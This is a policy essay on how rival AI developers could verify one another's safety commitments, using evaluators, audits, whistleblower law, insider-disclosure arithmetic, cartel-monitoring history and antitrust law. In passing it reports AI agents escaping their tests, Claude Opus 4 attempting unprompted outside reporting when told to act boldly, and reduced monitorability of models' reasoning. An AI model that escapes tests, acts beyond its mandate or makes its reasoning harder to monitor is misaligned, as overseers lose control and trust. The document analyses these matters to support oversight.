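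Someone other than the developer could assign the evaluators instead, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat, though each assignment would have to last several years. To keep auditors from growing too close to a client, American law requires the partner who leads a company's audit to step down after five years, and members of the audit team must wait a year before they can take certain senior jobs at the client. Those rules would suit embedded evaluators better than a new random draw every year.

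The best argument for the voluntary programs is their speed. METR's staff had employee-like access at Anthropic 33 days after Amodei promised it, and OpenAI announced its four assessors 65 days after Altman's pledge. A legislature would have taken much longer, and METR's findings about the summer of 2026 would not exist if everyone had waited for a law. Speed is a reason to start with voluntary programs, but it doesn't assure a rival that the evaluators will still be there next year.

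### Audits required by law or by the industry

Illinois will be the first state to make such checks compulsory. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. A developer that expects a bad result will not be able to cancel the audit. The choice of auditor could still weaken the audit, as happened with Gujarat's compulsory audits.

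Annual audits are also slow. In the earlier example, a patient developer would keep its promise if rivals had a 14 percent chance of catching a breach each quarter. With the same payoffs and one inspection a year, the auditor would have to catch about 66 percent of breaches, because a developer could gain from cheating for a year before anyone checked. An auditor that reads a full year of logs might manage that for a forbidden training run. An embedded evaluator who is there every week can miss a much larger share of breaches and still deter cheating.

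The word "audit" can describe very different amounts of work. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, launched an auditing institute called AVERI in January 2026. Its founding paper, which had 47 co-authors according to MINT Research, proposed four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should hold up even against deception. By the end of December, every signatory of the White House Accord should be able to say that it has hired an auditor. Stating the level would help competitors tell whether that means, for example, six weeks with a few models or permanent access to training records.

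The industry standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing in September could take over appointing evaluators. It could keep a list of approved evaluators, assign them, pay them from members' fees, and write a single contract with the same redaction rules for everyone. A developer could then no longer get more favorable terms by offering an evaluator rare access. The members would still have to avoid controlling the body, since all of them might prefer lenient oversight.

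The AI proposal is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, but lacks its legal support. The authority can fine or expel brokerage firms, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to the authority, so a firm that it expels loses most of its business. An AI developer that left a voluntary body could keep selling its models.

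## Case reports: employees and whistleblowers

A developer that turns away outside evaluators still employs people who know what it is training. Their knowledge matters most for promises that a company can break without leaving any trace outside, such as Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in capabilities research. If the company broke that promise, an engineer might see a colleague using the new model for that research on the third day.

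Five things have to happen before a rival learns of the breach:

1. An employee notices what the company did.
2. The employee recognizes it as a breach, which requires knowing what the company promised.
3. The employee tells someone.
4. The listener believes the employee.
5. The news reaches the rival.

Suppose half the people close to a breach notice it, half of those recognize it as a breach, 2 percent of those report it, and listeners believe 40 percent of the ones who do. Each insider then has a 0.2 percent chance of making a credible report. Even a credible report won't help the rival if it goes to a regulator that keeps it confidential.

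### What insiders have disclosed

Perhaps the clearest case of AI employees exposing a broken safety promise concerned computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new Superalignment team, which would study how to control AI far more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never provided anything near that amount and had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, according to about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. No outsider could have measured this. But the report came ten months after the promise, when the team's leaders had already resigned. OpenAI could also argue that 20 percent over four years need not mean 20 percent in the first year.

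The same month, press coverage revealed one reason former employees might have said so little. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after the coverage. The dispute showed that a competitor would have been wrong to find the silence of OpenAI's former staff reassuring, though it did not expose a broken safety commitment.

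In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and they asked for an anonymous way to raise them with a company's board, regulators and an independent organization. They did not accuse any company of breaking a particular commitment.

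Two prominent departures in 2026 also produced general warnings. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic shortly before Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

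About 100 million people saw Coxon's posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate then backed the same bill. The speaker of New York's City Council asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

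David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned a few weeks after Coxon. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wrote in an essay in The Atlantic that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's practice of releasing products and then fixing the problems guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. Robinson was unusually well placed to know whether a safety report was false, but in these accounts he criticized the company's methods and culture.

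A rival could not use either man's warning to decide whether a company was still keeping a particular promise. Coxon complained that the safety work was inadequate, a complaint he could have made about a company that had kept every commitment. But his account of why researchers carry on suggests that few of them would expect a company to slow down voluntarily.

Three other OpenAI employees had handled information more directly useful to competitors. Around 1 October, the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three referred to a drop in how well people could monitor the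 reasoning of Astra-class models and wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email, and that she had asked the IT department to remove that access. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI did not disclose its specific reasons, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, employees who work with evaluators or rivals may say less if they do not know which conversations could get them fired.

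The three also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR. OpenAI instead included METR among the embedded assessors it named about six weeks later, though it limited Apollo's contact with OpenAI staff.

### What the law protects

No major whistleblower law, in force or pending, protects an employee merely for reporting that a company broke a voluntary promise. The employee usually must also show a violation of law or a serious danger.

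| Law | Whom it protects | When it covers a broken promise that is not illegal |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and labor code | Employees | When safety staff reasonably believe there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and contractors | When there is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| EU whistleblower rules | Employees, contractors, former staff and others | Not unless the conduct also breaches EU law |
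| Federal AI whistleblower bill (proposed) | Employees, and contractors in one version | When there is a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security |

Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, an employee who reports a breach of one is reporting a violation of law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the protection for such reports covers all employees. A smaller group, whose work includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report dangers that involve no violation of law, if the danger comes from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to the text in the legal database Counsel Stack, the act also prohibits contracts that would stop this group from making such reports.

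Employees have much weaker protection when they report a broken promise that is outside the company's published framework. Suppose Anthropic left its 14-day wait out of the framework it publishes to satisfy SB 53. If the company claimed to have waited when it had not, an employee could still report it for a false statement about managing catastrophic risk. But an employee who reported only that Anthropic had quietly stopped waiting would probably have to show a catastrophic danger, which is hard to do for a single early use of a model. Rivals that want employees to be able to report breaches should therefore ask each other to put shared promises in their published frameworks.

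California's SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, as LawAI notes, although an employee who suffers retaliation can also sue for damages. Whistleblowers' reports may never reach a competitor. They go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company, and California exempts them from its public records law, according to the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report on them, but only with anonymized and aggregated information.

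The EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an anonymous channel in November 2025 for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. From August 2026, EU protection against retaliation covers reports about the Act. An engineer could use the channel to report that a developer had concealed a model's training compute from the European Commission, but not that it had broken a purely private promise to a competitor.

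The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of the gap in American law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to a committee (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no later action. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. By mid-October, the full House and a Senate committee had passed their versions of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The defense bill could still become law without the amendment, because negotiators can leave amendments out.

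Sayidali and colleagues support the bill mainly because many of the most serious risks from AI are not yet illegal. They give the example of an employee who foresaw that a model might escape from its tests, as OpenAI's agents did, and warned the government. It is unclear whether current law would protect that employee, but the bill would if the danger was substantial and specific. The bill might not protect an employee who reported that a developer had broken a pacing agreement by training a model two weeks early, because the early training might not pose a substantial and specific danger.

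### Confidentiality agreements and shares

Employees of AI companies sign confidentiality agreements because a rival could profit from their knowledge of training methods. Senator Chuck Grassley argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements also discourage disclosures to the government, according to his office's *ICYMI Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*. A lawful agreement may not prevent someone from reporting a crime, but few engineers know the exact limits, and a lawsuit is expensive even for an employee who wins.

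Shares give staff another reason to stay quiet. If an engineer owns $5 million of a company's shares and news of a breach would cut the price by 10 percent, speaking up would cost the engineer $500,000 even if nobody retaliates. At a publicly listed company the loss is immediate, but employees can sell their shares on the market and then have less to lose. Employees of a private company often depend on it to arrange a sale, so they may worry for much longer about offending it.

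### Who exposes corporate fraud

Research on corporate fraud gives some idea of how often employees speak up despite these pressures. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They attributed 17 percent of detections to employees, compared with 13 percent to the media, 10 percent to auditors and 7 percent to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82 percent said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

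Rewards appear to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. In health care, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The government pays many American medical bills, and the False Claims Act gives a person who exposes fraud against the government 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so the law may not explain the whole gap, but the result fits the laboratory evidence that rewards break up cartels.

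An AI employee would rarely qualify for such a payment, because a company that breaks a pacing promise usually takes no money from the government. The SEC also rewards informants, paying them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. An employee might therefore earn a reward for proving that Anthropic had lied to its shareholders about a pause, but probably not for proving only that it had abandoned a promise it once meant to keep.

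The 2010 study could count only detected frauds. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated how many go undetected by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002. These companies had to hire new auditors and faced closer scrutiny from everyone else. The extra frauds this exposed suggested that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. If employees account for 17 percent of detections, they expose roughly 6 percent of all frauds.

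It is hard to say whether AI employees would do better. Many joined the industry because they worry about its dangers, and 1,171 signed the July statement calling for tools to pace development. But employees know that accounting fraud is wrong, whereas an AI employee may think that breaking a pause was sensible or that the promise was badly worded.

### The chance that at least one person speaks

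A large training run involves many people, so a rival might hope that someone will disclose a breach even if each person is very unlikely to. If each of n insiders independently has a chance p of disclosing a breach in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance that each insider discloses | 20 insiders | 200 insiders | 1,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% a year | 1% | 10% | 39% |
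| 0.2% a year | 4% | 33% | 86% |
| 1% a year | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

With 200 insiders and a 0.2 percent chance each, the chance of disclosure is 33 percent a year, or about 10 percent a quarter. In the earlier worked example, a patient developer kept its promise if the chance of detection was at least about 14 percent a quarter. Disclosure by employees alone would reach that level with about 300 insiders. With 200, an evaluator or a sample of logs would need to add about 5 percent a quarter.

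The fraud research suggests caution about these figures. Twenty insiders would produce a 6 percent chance of exposure if each had a 0.3 percent chance of speaking, as would 200 insiders with a 0.03 percent chance each. The comparison is loose because frauds often last more than a year and nobody knows how many employees knew about a typical one.

The formula also assumes that each insider decides independently, which is rarely true. Insiders own the same shares, have the same managers, and may have heard the same lawyer explain why the company's conduct was allowed. Suppose that in nine breaches out of ten the staff accept the company's explanation and nobody speaks, while in the tenth each of 200 insiders has a 2 percent chance of speaking. The average chance per person is still 0.2 percent, but the chance that anyone speaks falls from 33 percent to about 10 percent. Adding more insiders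 would hardly raise it, because someone is already almost certain to speak in the tenth case.

Employees also directly influence each other's decisions to report. An employee may stay silent on the assumption that one of the many colleagues who know the same thing will report it. Colleagues can also make it easier to speak up, since 13 people who sign a letter together are harder to punish than one. A developer planning a breach could not easily predict which way its staff would behave, and this uncertainty may discourage cheating.

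More potential informers also mean more mistaken reports. Suppose a company breaks its promise in one year out of ten, and each of its 200 insiders has a 0.05 percent chance of wrongly reporting a breach in any honest year. Mistaken reports would appear in about 10 percent of the honest years, and fewer than three alarms in ten would be correct. A rival should therefore treat a report as a reason to ask for the logs, and resume racing only if the logs confirm the breach or the developer refuses to show them.

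### When AI agents do the work

AI agents are taking over work that once required many engineers, which reduces the number of people who could report a breach. If a training run that needed 200 people needs only 20, the chance of a disclosure falls from 33 percent to 4 percent a year. To restore the original chance, each remaining person would have to be about ten times as likely to speak. The people who remain would probably be senior staff with the most shares and the closest ties to management, so each may well be less likely to speak.

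AI agents could in principle report misconduct themselves. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to alert outsiders to apparent wrongdoing when testers gave it the means and told it to act boldly. Competitors could not rely on this, because the developer controls what its agents can send outside the company and could train them not to report misconduct. An agent may also misunderstand what it sees, or mistake a test for a real crime.

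AI agents leave better records than people. Two engineers can agree in conversation to break a commitment without leaving a record, while an agent needs instructions, which the company's monitoring systems normally log. An embedded evaluator with access to those logs could find an order to start a forbidden training run even if only five people knew about it. The logs could be incomplete, so rivals would still want some human witnesses to say whether anyone had switched the logging off.

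### Whether relying on informers makes companies secretive

A developer that expects its staff to inform on it has a reason to tell them less. It could divide a project so that each team sees only a small part, or share the training schedule with only a dozen people. This would reduce the chance of disclosure, but it would also make the company's models less safe, because engineers who can't see each other's work are less likely to notice each other's mistakes.

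Leaks to the press can also damage cooperation between companies. On 1 September, The Information published an article about concerns that OpenAI's Astra was harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues denied being its source and wrote that the article had undermined their work on limits that several companies would accept. Like the accidental leaks about OpenAI's Q* and Orion, the article left outsiders to judge a technical claim without the evidence.

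Supporters of whistleblower protection reply that people usually go to the press after other routes have failed. Of the employees who had received SEC rewards by 2020, roughly four in five had first raised their concerns inside the company. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found that companies whose staff used internal reporting systems more later faced fewer serious lawsuits and smaller government fines. This does not prove that the systems prevented the trouble, because better-run companies may attract more reports, but it suggests that a high number of internal reports is not necessarily a sign of misconduct.

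SB 53 already requires large developers to give some of their staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. LawAI explains that the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to its board. If the channel works, an employee has less reason to call a journalist, and the company has less reason to hide its plans from its own staff. But a breach handled this way stays inside the company, so rivals don't learn of it.

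Two developers could solve this by agreeing to let any employee report a suspected breach to their shared evaluator without telling a manager or breaking a confidentiality agreement. The evaluator would check the report against the logs and pass on only a verdict. *Right to Warn* called for something similar in 2024. The agreement could also require that at least 100 people outside the training team be able to see the training schedule, so that neither developer could lawfully reduce its number of witnesses without its rival's consent.

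## Historical records: how cartels watched their members

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to keep prices high, usually by limiting how much each of them sells. Courts won't enforce these agreements where they are illegal, so members have to catch cheats themselves. Each member earns the most by secretly cheating while the others comply, and an AI developer that has promised restraint faces a similar incentive. When authorities break up a cartel, they often publish its sales reports and minutes, which show how rivals checked on each other with a lot of money at stake.

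### Secret discounts and price wars

In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler argued that a cartel's main problem is detecting secret price cuts. Rivals soon hear about a discount offered to many customers, so a member that cheats will offer it quietly to a few large buyers. The other members see only that they are losing business, and must decide whether they have lost more than chance would explain. Stigler thought that collusion was easiest to police when governments bought by sealed bid and then announced every price publicly. AI developers have less evidence to work with than Stigler's firms did, because a secret training run doesn't affect rivals' sales until the model is ready.

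Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled this problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Each firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals produce, so a low price may mean that someone has cheated or that customers are buying less. The firms therefore agree that if the price falls below a certain level, they will all compete hard for a fixed time and then return to the agreement. In the model, this threat stops anyone from cheating, but price wars still break out when weak demand pushes the price below that level. The firms know that nobody has cheated, but they fight anyway because excusing low prices would make cheating profitable.

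Porter had already looked for this pattern in *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983), using weekly records of the Joint Executive Committee, a railroad cartel that controlled freight from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s. The railroads did switch between cooperation and price wars, and their agreement survived several of these wars. Allowing for other influences, their prices were about two-thirds higher when they cooperated.

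### The Sugar Institute

Fourteen American sugar refiners dealt with doubtful evidence more gently. In December 1927 they formed a trade association, the Sugar Institute, which lasted until the Supreme Court outlawed most of its practices in 1936. The Institute never set prices or quotas, but its rules banned secret discounts and almost anything that could disguise one. For example, a refiner that sold water-damaged sugar cheaply had to report the amount, place, reason and price, because the sugar might be undamaged and the sale a secret discount for a favored customer. Historians know what the refiners said in private because Louis Placé, the vice president of one refinery, wrote more than 500 pages of notes on the meetings for a few colleagues.

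The sugar refiners reported their production, deliveries and stocks to the Sugar Institute, which sent back industry totals and kept each firm's figures confidential. Genesove and Mullin (1999), in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, found that the largest firms were the least willing to share information. No refiner had to file a report it had not agreed to. The Institute never audited the statistics, but Genesove and Mullin found no sign of false figures except in reports on undelivered orders. They suggest this was partly because a false figure would have had to match both the refiner's purchases of raw sugar and what brokers and customers knew. Similarly, suppliers' delivery records could make it harder for an AI developer to falsify its list of chips.

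The Institute checked conduct more closely than statistics. Its investigators examined refiners' stocks and the records of firms that bought and stored sugar. A refiner that suspected another took its evidence to a weekly meeting, where the accused could reply. One investigator produced an invoice that seemed to prove the refiner Godchaux had made a forbidden sale to a Detroit broker. Placé examined the invoice and concluded that it was only part of Godchaux's bookkeeping, and the Institute told every member about the error. Placé still suspected Godchaux of planning to supply the broker but would not act on bad evidence.

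When an accusation proved true, the refiner usually confessed or blamed its broker, and then stopped. The others rarely retaliated against a single breach. If a refiner persisted, they copied its violation. For example, if it undercharged for freight, they soon matched its freight rates. They threatened to abandon the rules altogether only in parts of the South, where refiners were breaking many rules at once. The refiners tolerated some cheating to avoid punishing the innocent. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, firms accept needless price wars to prevent all cheating.

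Members could also suspend a rule openly. When a Cuban refiner undercut them in the South, the Institute let members match the refiner's terms if they first told the Institute which competitor they were responding to and exactly where. OpenAI has a clause about relaxing its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model. Requiring the same kind of notice would make that clause less likely to lead one developer after another to relax its safeguards.

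This transparency had drawbacks for the refiners. Large buyers in Buffalo wanted sugar delivered by barge and would have paid the higher rail rate for it, but the Institute refused to allow this because barges offered too many ways to hide a discount. Whenever the Institute closed one loophole, some refiners found another, and it had to issue a new interpretation of the rules. AI developers may likewise have to give up convenient but legitimate practices, such as running small experiments at undeclared sites, and keep revising their definition of a training run.

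### Making a cheat pay its rivals

Refiners posted their sugar prices openly. Makers of citric acid and of lysine, an additive for animal feed, negotiated prices privately with industrial buyers, so their cartels of the early 1990s watched quantities instead. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, describe how the five leading makers of citric acid kept to their agreed market shares:

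1. Every month, each company reported its sales to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, one of the five.
2. The executive put the figures together and telephoned them to the other members.
3. Independent Swiss auditors checked the reported sales.
4. A company that exceeded its quota in one year had to buy citric acid the next year from companies that had fallen short.

In November 1991, the cartel's members decided that Haarmann and Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland. Each member's production stayed very close to the plan.

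An invented example shows why the purchases discouraged cheating. Suppose a pound costs $0.80 to make and the agreed price is $1.20. A company that secretly charges $1.10 and sells an extra million pounds makes $300,000. If it must then buy a million pounds from its rivals at $1.20 and produce a million fewer pounds itself, it gives up $400,000, for a net loss of $100,000. The rivals recover their lost profit without a price war. But if the cheat reports only half of its extra sales, it has to buy only half as much and gains $100,000 overall.

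The lysine cartel had this weakness. Its members sent their sales figures to Kanji Mimoto, an employee of Ajinomoto, the largest producer, who compiled them into monthly scorecards. Ajinomoto itself hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, nearly 5 percent of its 1992 quota. Another member, Cheil, later told the European Commission that it had given the others misleading figures. The cartel still largely succeeded until 1995, when the FBI raided it. Mark Whitacre, an Archer Daniels Midland executive, had been secretly recording its meetings for the bureau.

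Harrington and Skrzypacz explain why cartel members might report their sales honestly even without reliable audits. If everyone knows that customers bought 185,000 tons and the reports add up to only 181,500, someone has hidden 3,500 tons. Nobody knows who, but the members can deter lying by agreeing to punish everyone when the totals don't match. They can also sustain honest reporting without knowing the total, as long as demand is not too volatile. Chip suppliers' sales could provide a similar total for AI, though outside estimates still leave many chips without a known owner. There is no comparable total for checking how many experiments developers run or how they use an unreleased model.

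### AC-Treuhand, a professional supervisor

Members that distrusted each other could also hire an outsider to help monitor them. From 1971 to 1999, Europe's main producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics and rubber, divided up their market under a written contract. From 1993 they employed AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consulting firm that had taken over this work from another Swiss company. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10 December 2003*, an independent body monitored the members' detailed sales data. A company that strayed from its market share had to compensate the others, or the cartel reassigned some of its customers.

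AC-Treuhand also hid evidence of the cartel. It kept copies of the contract in its safe and wrote the agreed market shares on pink and red papers that nobody could take out of its offices. It reimbursed members' travel costs so that their accounts would not show trips to Zurich, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines members of organic peroxides cartel* (2003).

AC-Treuhand described its work as clerical and mostly unrelated to the cartel. In the Court of First Instance's *AC-Treuhand AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2008), it admitted that until 1995 or 1996 it had calculated how far each producer deviated from its quota. Another company, working for AC-Treuhand, audited the producers' sales figures every three to six months, but AC-Treuhand said those audits served only lawful market statistics. The court did not settle every dispute about the firm's role,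 because the firm's admissions were enough to make it liable.

The cartel ended when its members could no longer agree on quotas. A few months later Akzo, a founding member with about 43 percent of the European market, confessed to the Commission and paid no fine. The other producers paid a total of nearly €70 million. AC-Treuhand, the cartel's outside supervisor, paid only €1,000 because the Commission had rarely pursued a firm of this kind. AC-Treuhand had helped the producers watch each other for years, but the firm could not make them agree on new terms or stop Akzo from confessing.

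### How long cartels last and why they end

In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed many studies and found that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year and others last a decade or more. Cheating and poor monitoring end some cartels, but Levenstein and Suslow consider it a more serious problem when new competitors enter the market or members cannot adjust their agreement to changing conditions.

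Both problems would affect AI developers. After the Sugar Institute raised prices, imports of refined sugar, mostly from Cuba, grew from less than 0.5 percent of American consumption to almost 15 percent in 1933. Developers outside the White House Accord, including every Chinese one, could gain in the same way if its members slowed down. The second problem may be worse, since a compute limit can become outdated within a year or two. A five-year agreement would cover the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain for safety research, but one that collapsed within a year would not.

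*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), a later study by the same two economists, found that cartels with a compensation scheme were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheating were significantly more likely to. Retaliation may not have caused the breakups, because cartels whose members cheat more will also see more retaliation. The finding still gives AI developers a reason to plan a milder response to suspected cheating than a return to racing.

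These findings come mostly from cartels that were caught, a limitation Harrington warns about in *The Anatomy of a Cartel Price Path* (2006). His *How Do Cartels Operate?* (2006) bases its account of cartel methods on about 20 European Commission decisions. Relying on discovered cartels could bias the findings in either direction. The most skillful cartels may never appear in the data, which would make monitoring look less effective than it is. But cartels with scorecards and auditors leave more evidence for prosecutors, so researchers may overestimate how many cartels used such methods. The Sugar Institute and the railroad cartel are useful partly because they operated more or less openly.

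### Confession programs

Akzo escaped a fine through a leniency program, which offers immunity to the first member to report a cartel. The United States greatly strengthened its program in 1993 by making immunity automatic for a company that confesses before an investigation begins. The US program's apparent success led the European Commission to adopt one too (Harrington and Chang, 2009, *Birth and Death of Cartels*).

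The effect of these programs is hard to measure because nobody can count the hidden cartels. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) found that American authorities discovered more cartels just after the 1993 change and then fewer than before it, as one would expect if the program first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Evidence on the European program of 1996 is more mixed. That program gave companies less certainty, because a firm that confessed might wait years to learn how much of its fine the Commission would cancel.

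In the laboratory, too, leniency made people less willing to form cartels. But leniency depends on each member's fear that another will confess first, and a developer that breaks a safety promise may have no partner in the breach. The nearest equivalent would be immunity for companies that helped the developer, such as a cloud provider that had left chips off a declaration. Leniency would also threaten any safety agreement that was itself illegal, because a developer that wanted to leave could report the agreement and gain immunity while its rivals paid the fines.

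### Where AI developers differ from cartels

The cartels could count what they wanted to monitor. Either the factory or the customer could confirm a shipment of citric acid, for example. Among AI developers' commitments, limits on training compute come closest to being this easy to count. Careful testing and restraint in using a model internally have no natural unit, so the Sugar Institute's hearings are a better guide to verifying them than the lysine scorecards.

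Cartels could also undo much of the harm from a breach. A company that sold too much lysine could buy the same amount from its rivals, but a developer that trained a forbidden model cannot return what it learned. It could postpone the release or leave an equal number of chips idle the next quarter. Either would take away part of the gain, but not enough if the model had already helped to design its successor. Detection therefore has to come sooner for AI than it did for lysine. Illinois's annual audits would be slow even compared with the citric acid producers, who reported every month, and the sugar refiners, who met every week.

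In other respects AI developers are better placed than cartels, because they can sign enforceable contracts, publish the rules, and protect employees who report a breach. The peroxide producers kept their agreement going for 29 years without any of these. But exposure of their secret could have ruined them all, so each had a reason to settle disputes quietly. Developers would risk less by leaving a lawful agreement.

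A safety agreement is supposed to protect the public, but a cartel that raises prices at its customers' expense can also claim a worthy purpose. The Sugar Institute called its rules a Code of Ethics and said they ended discrimination between customers. Within a year of its founding, the margin over direct costs had doubled as a share of the sugar price. A pause in AI development could also let developers charge more for their existing models, so an outsider would want evidence that the pause was improving safety.

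### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. Courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output without considering whether it had benefits, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. A court might see a joint promise to delay more capable models as a limit on output or innovation.

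Safety is a weak legal defense for an agreement between rivals to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law does not let competitors argue that competition itself is unreasonable. Agreements about the speed of research can also break the law. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled without admitting it.

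The European Union's treaties prohibit agreements that restrict competition, including competition in technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete in cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the agreement. A pacing agreement among AI developers would hold back a risky product rather than a safeguard, but it would also limit how fast competitors improve what they sell.

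EU law exempts some restrictive agreements. The agreement must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. Developers could argue that an agreement meets the first two conditions by making models safer. The last would be hard to meet if every leading company accepted the same limit. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether they qualify, and they can be fined up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue if they are wrong.

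The law on exchanging information depends much more on the details. In 1921 the US Supreme Court ruled against hardwood producers that reported the price and buyer of every sale to their association, which passed the reports on to all members. In 1925 the court accepted an association of flooring makers, partly because, as Genesove and Mullin explain, it shared summaries of its members' past figures with the whole trade. The same broad distinction still applies in the US and Europe. Sharing old, combined figures carries the least legal risk, and sharing one company's future plans carries the most.

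American agencies used to say that they would not normally challenge health-care surveys if a third party ran them and the data were at least three months old and came from at least five firms, none of which supplied more than a quarter of any figure. Companies in other industries used these conditions as a guide. The agencies withdrew the assurance in 2023, but the accord's five developers might not have met the conditions anyway, since one of them could easily account for more than a quarter of the total compute.

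The table applies these rules to agreements AI developers might make. The last column is only a rough guide, because a court would look at the details.

| Arrangement | What rivals learn | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone to publish its promises and test results | Whatever it publishes | Low, unless a private understanding lies behind it |
| Developers share methods for catching rogue agents | Safety techniques | Fairly low, if they leave out commercial plans |
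| Developers adopt a common safety test, and an evaluator reports who passed | A pass or a fail | Moderate; it depends on whether the test shuts out competitors |
| Developers tell each other when their next models will be ready | Future plans | High |
| Developers agree on a pause or a limit on training compute | That everyone will slow down | Highest |

An evaluator that passes on only a verdict, as described earlier, would help in the middle of this table because rivals would learn little, but it could not make an unlawful agreement legal. In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected AC-Treuhand's argument that it could not have joined a cartel in a market where it sold nothing. The court upheld two fines of €174,000 for the firm's work for producers of heat stabilizers, which are also used in plastics. An intermediary is liable if it knowingly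 and actively helps to run a cartel. If a limit on the pace of AI development broke EU law, METR or any other evaluator that policed it could also be liable.

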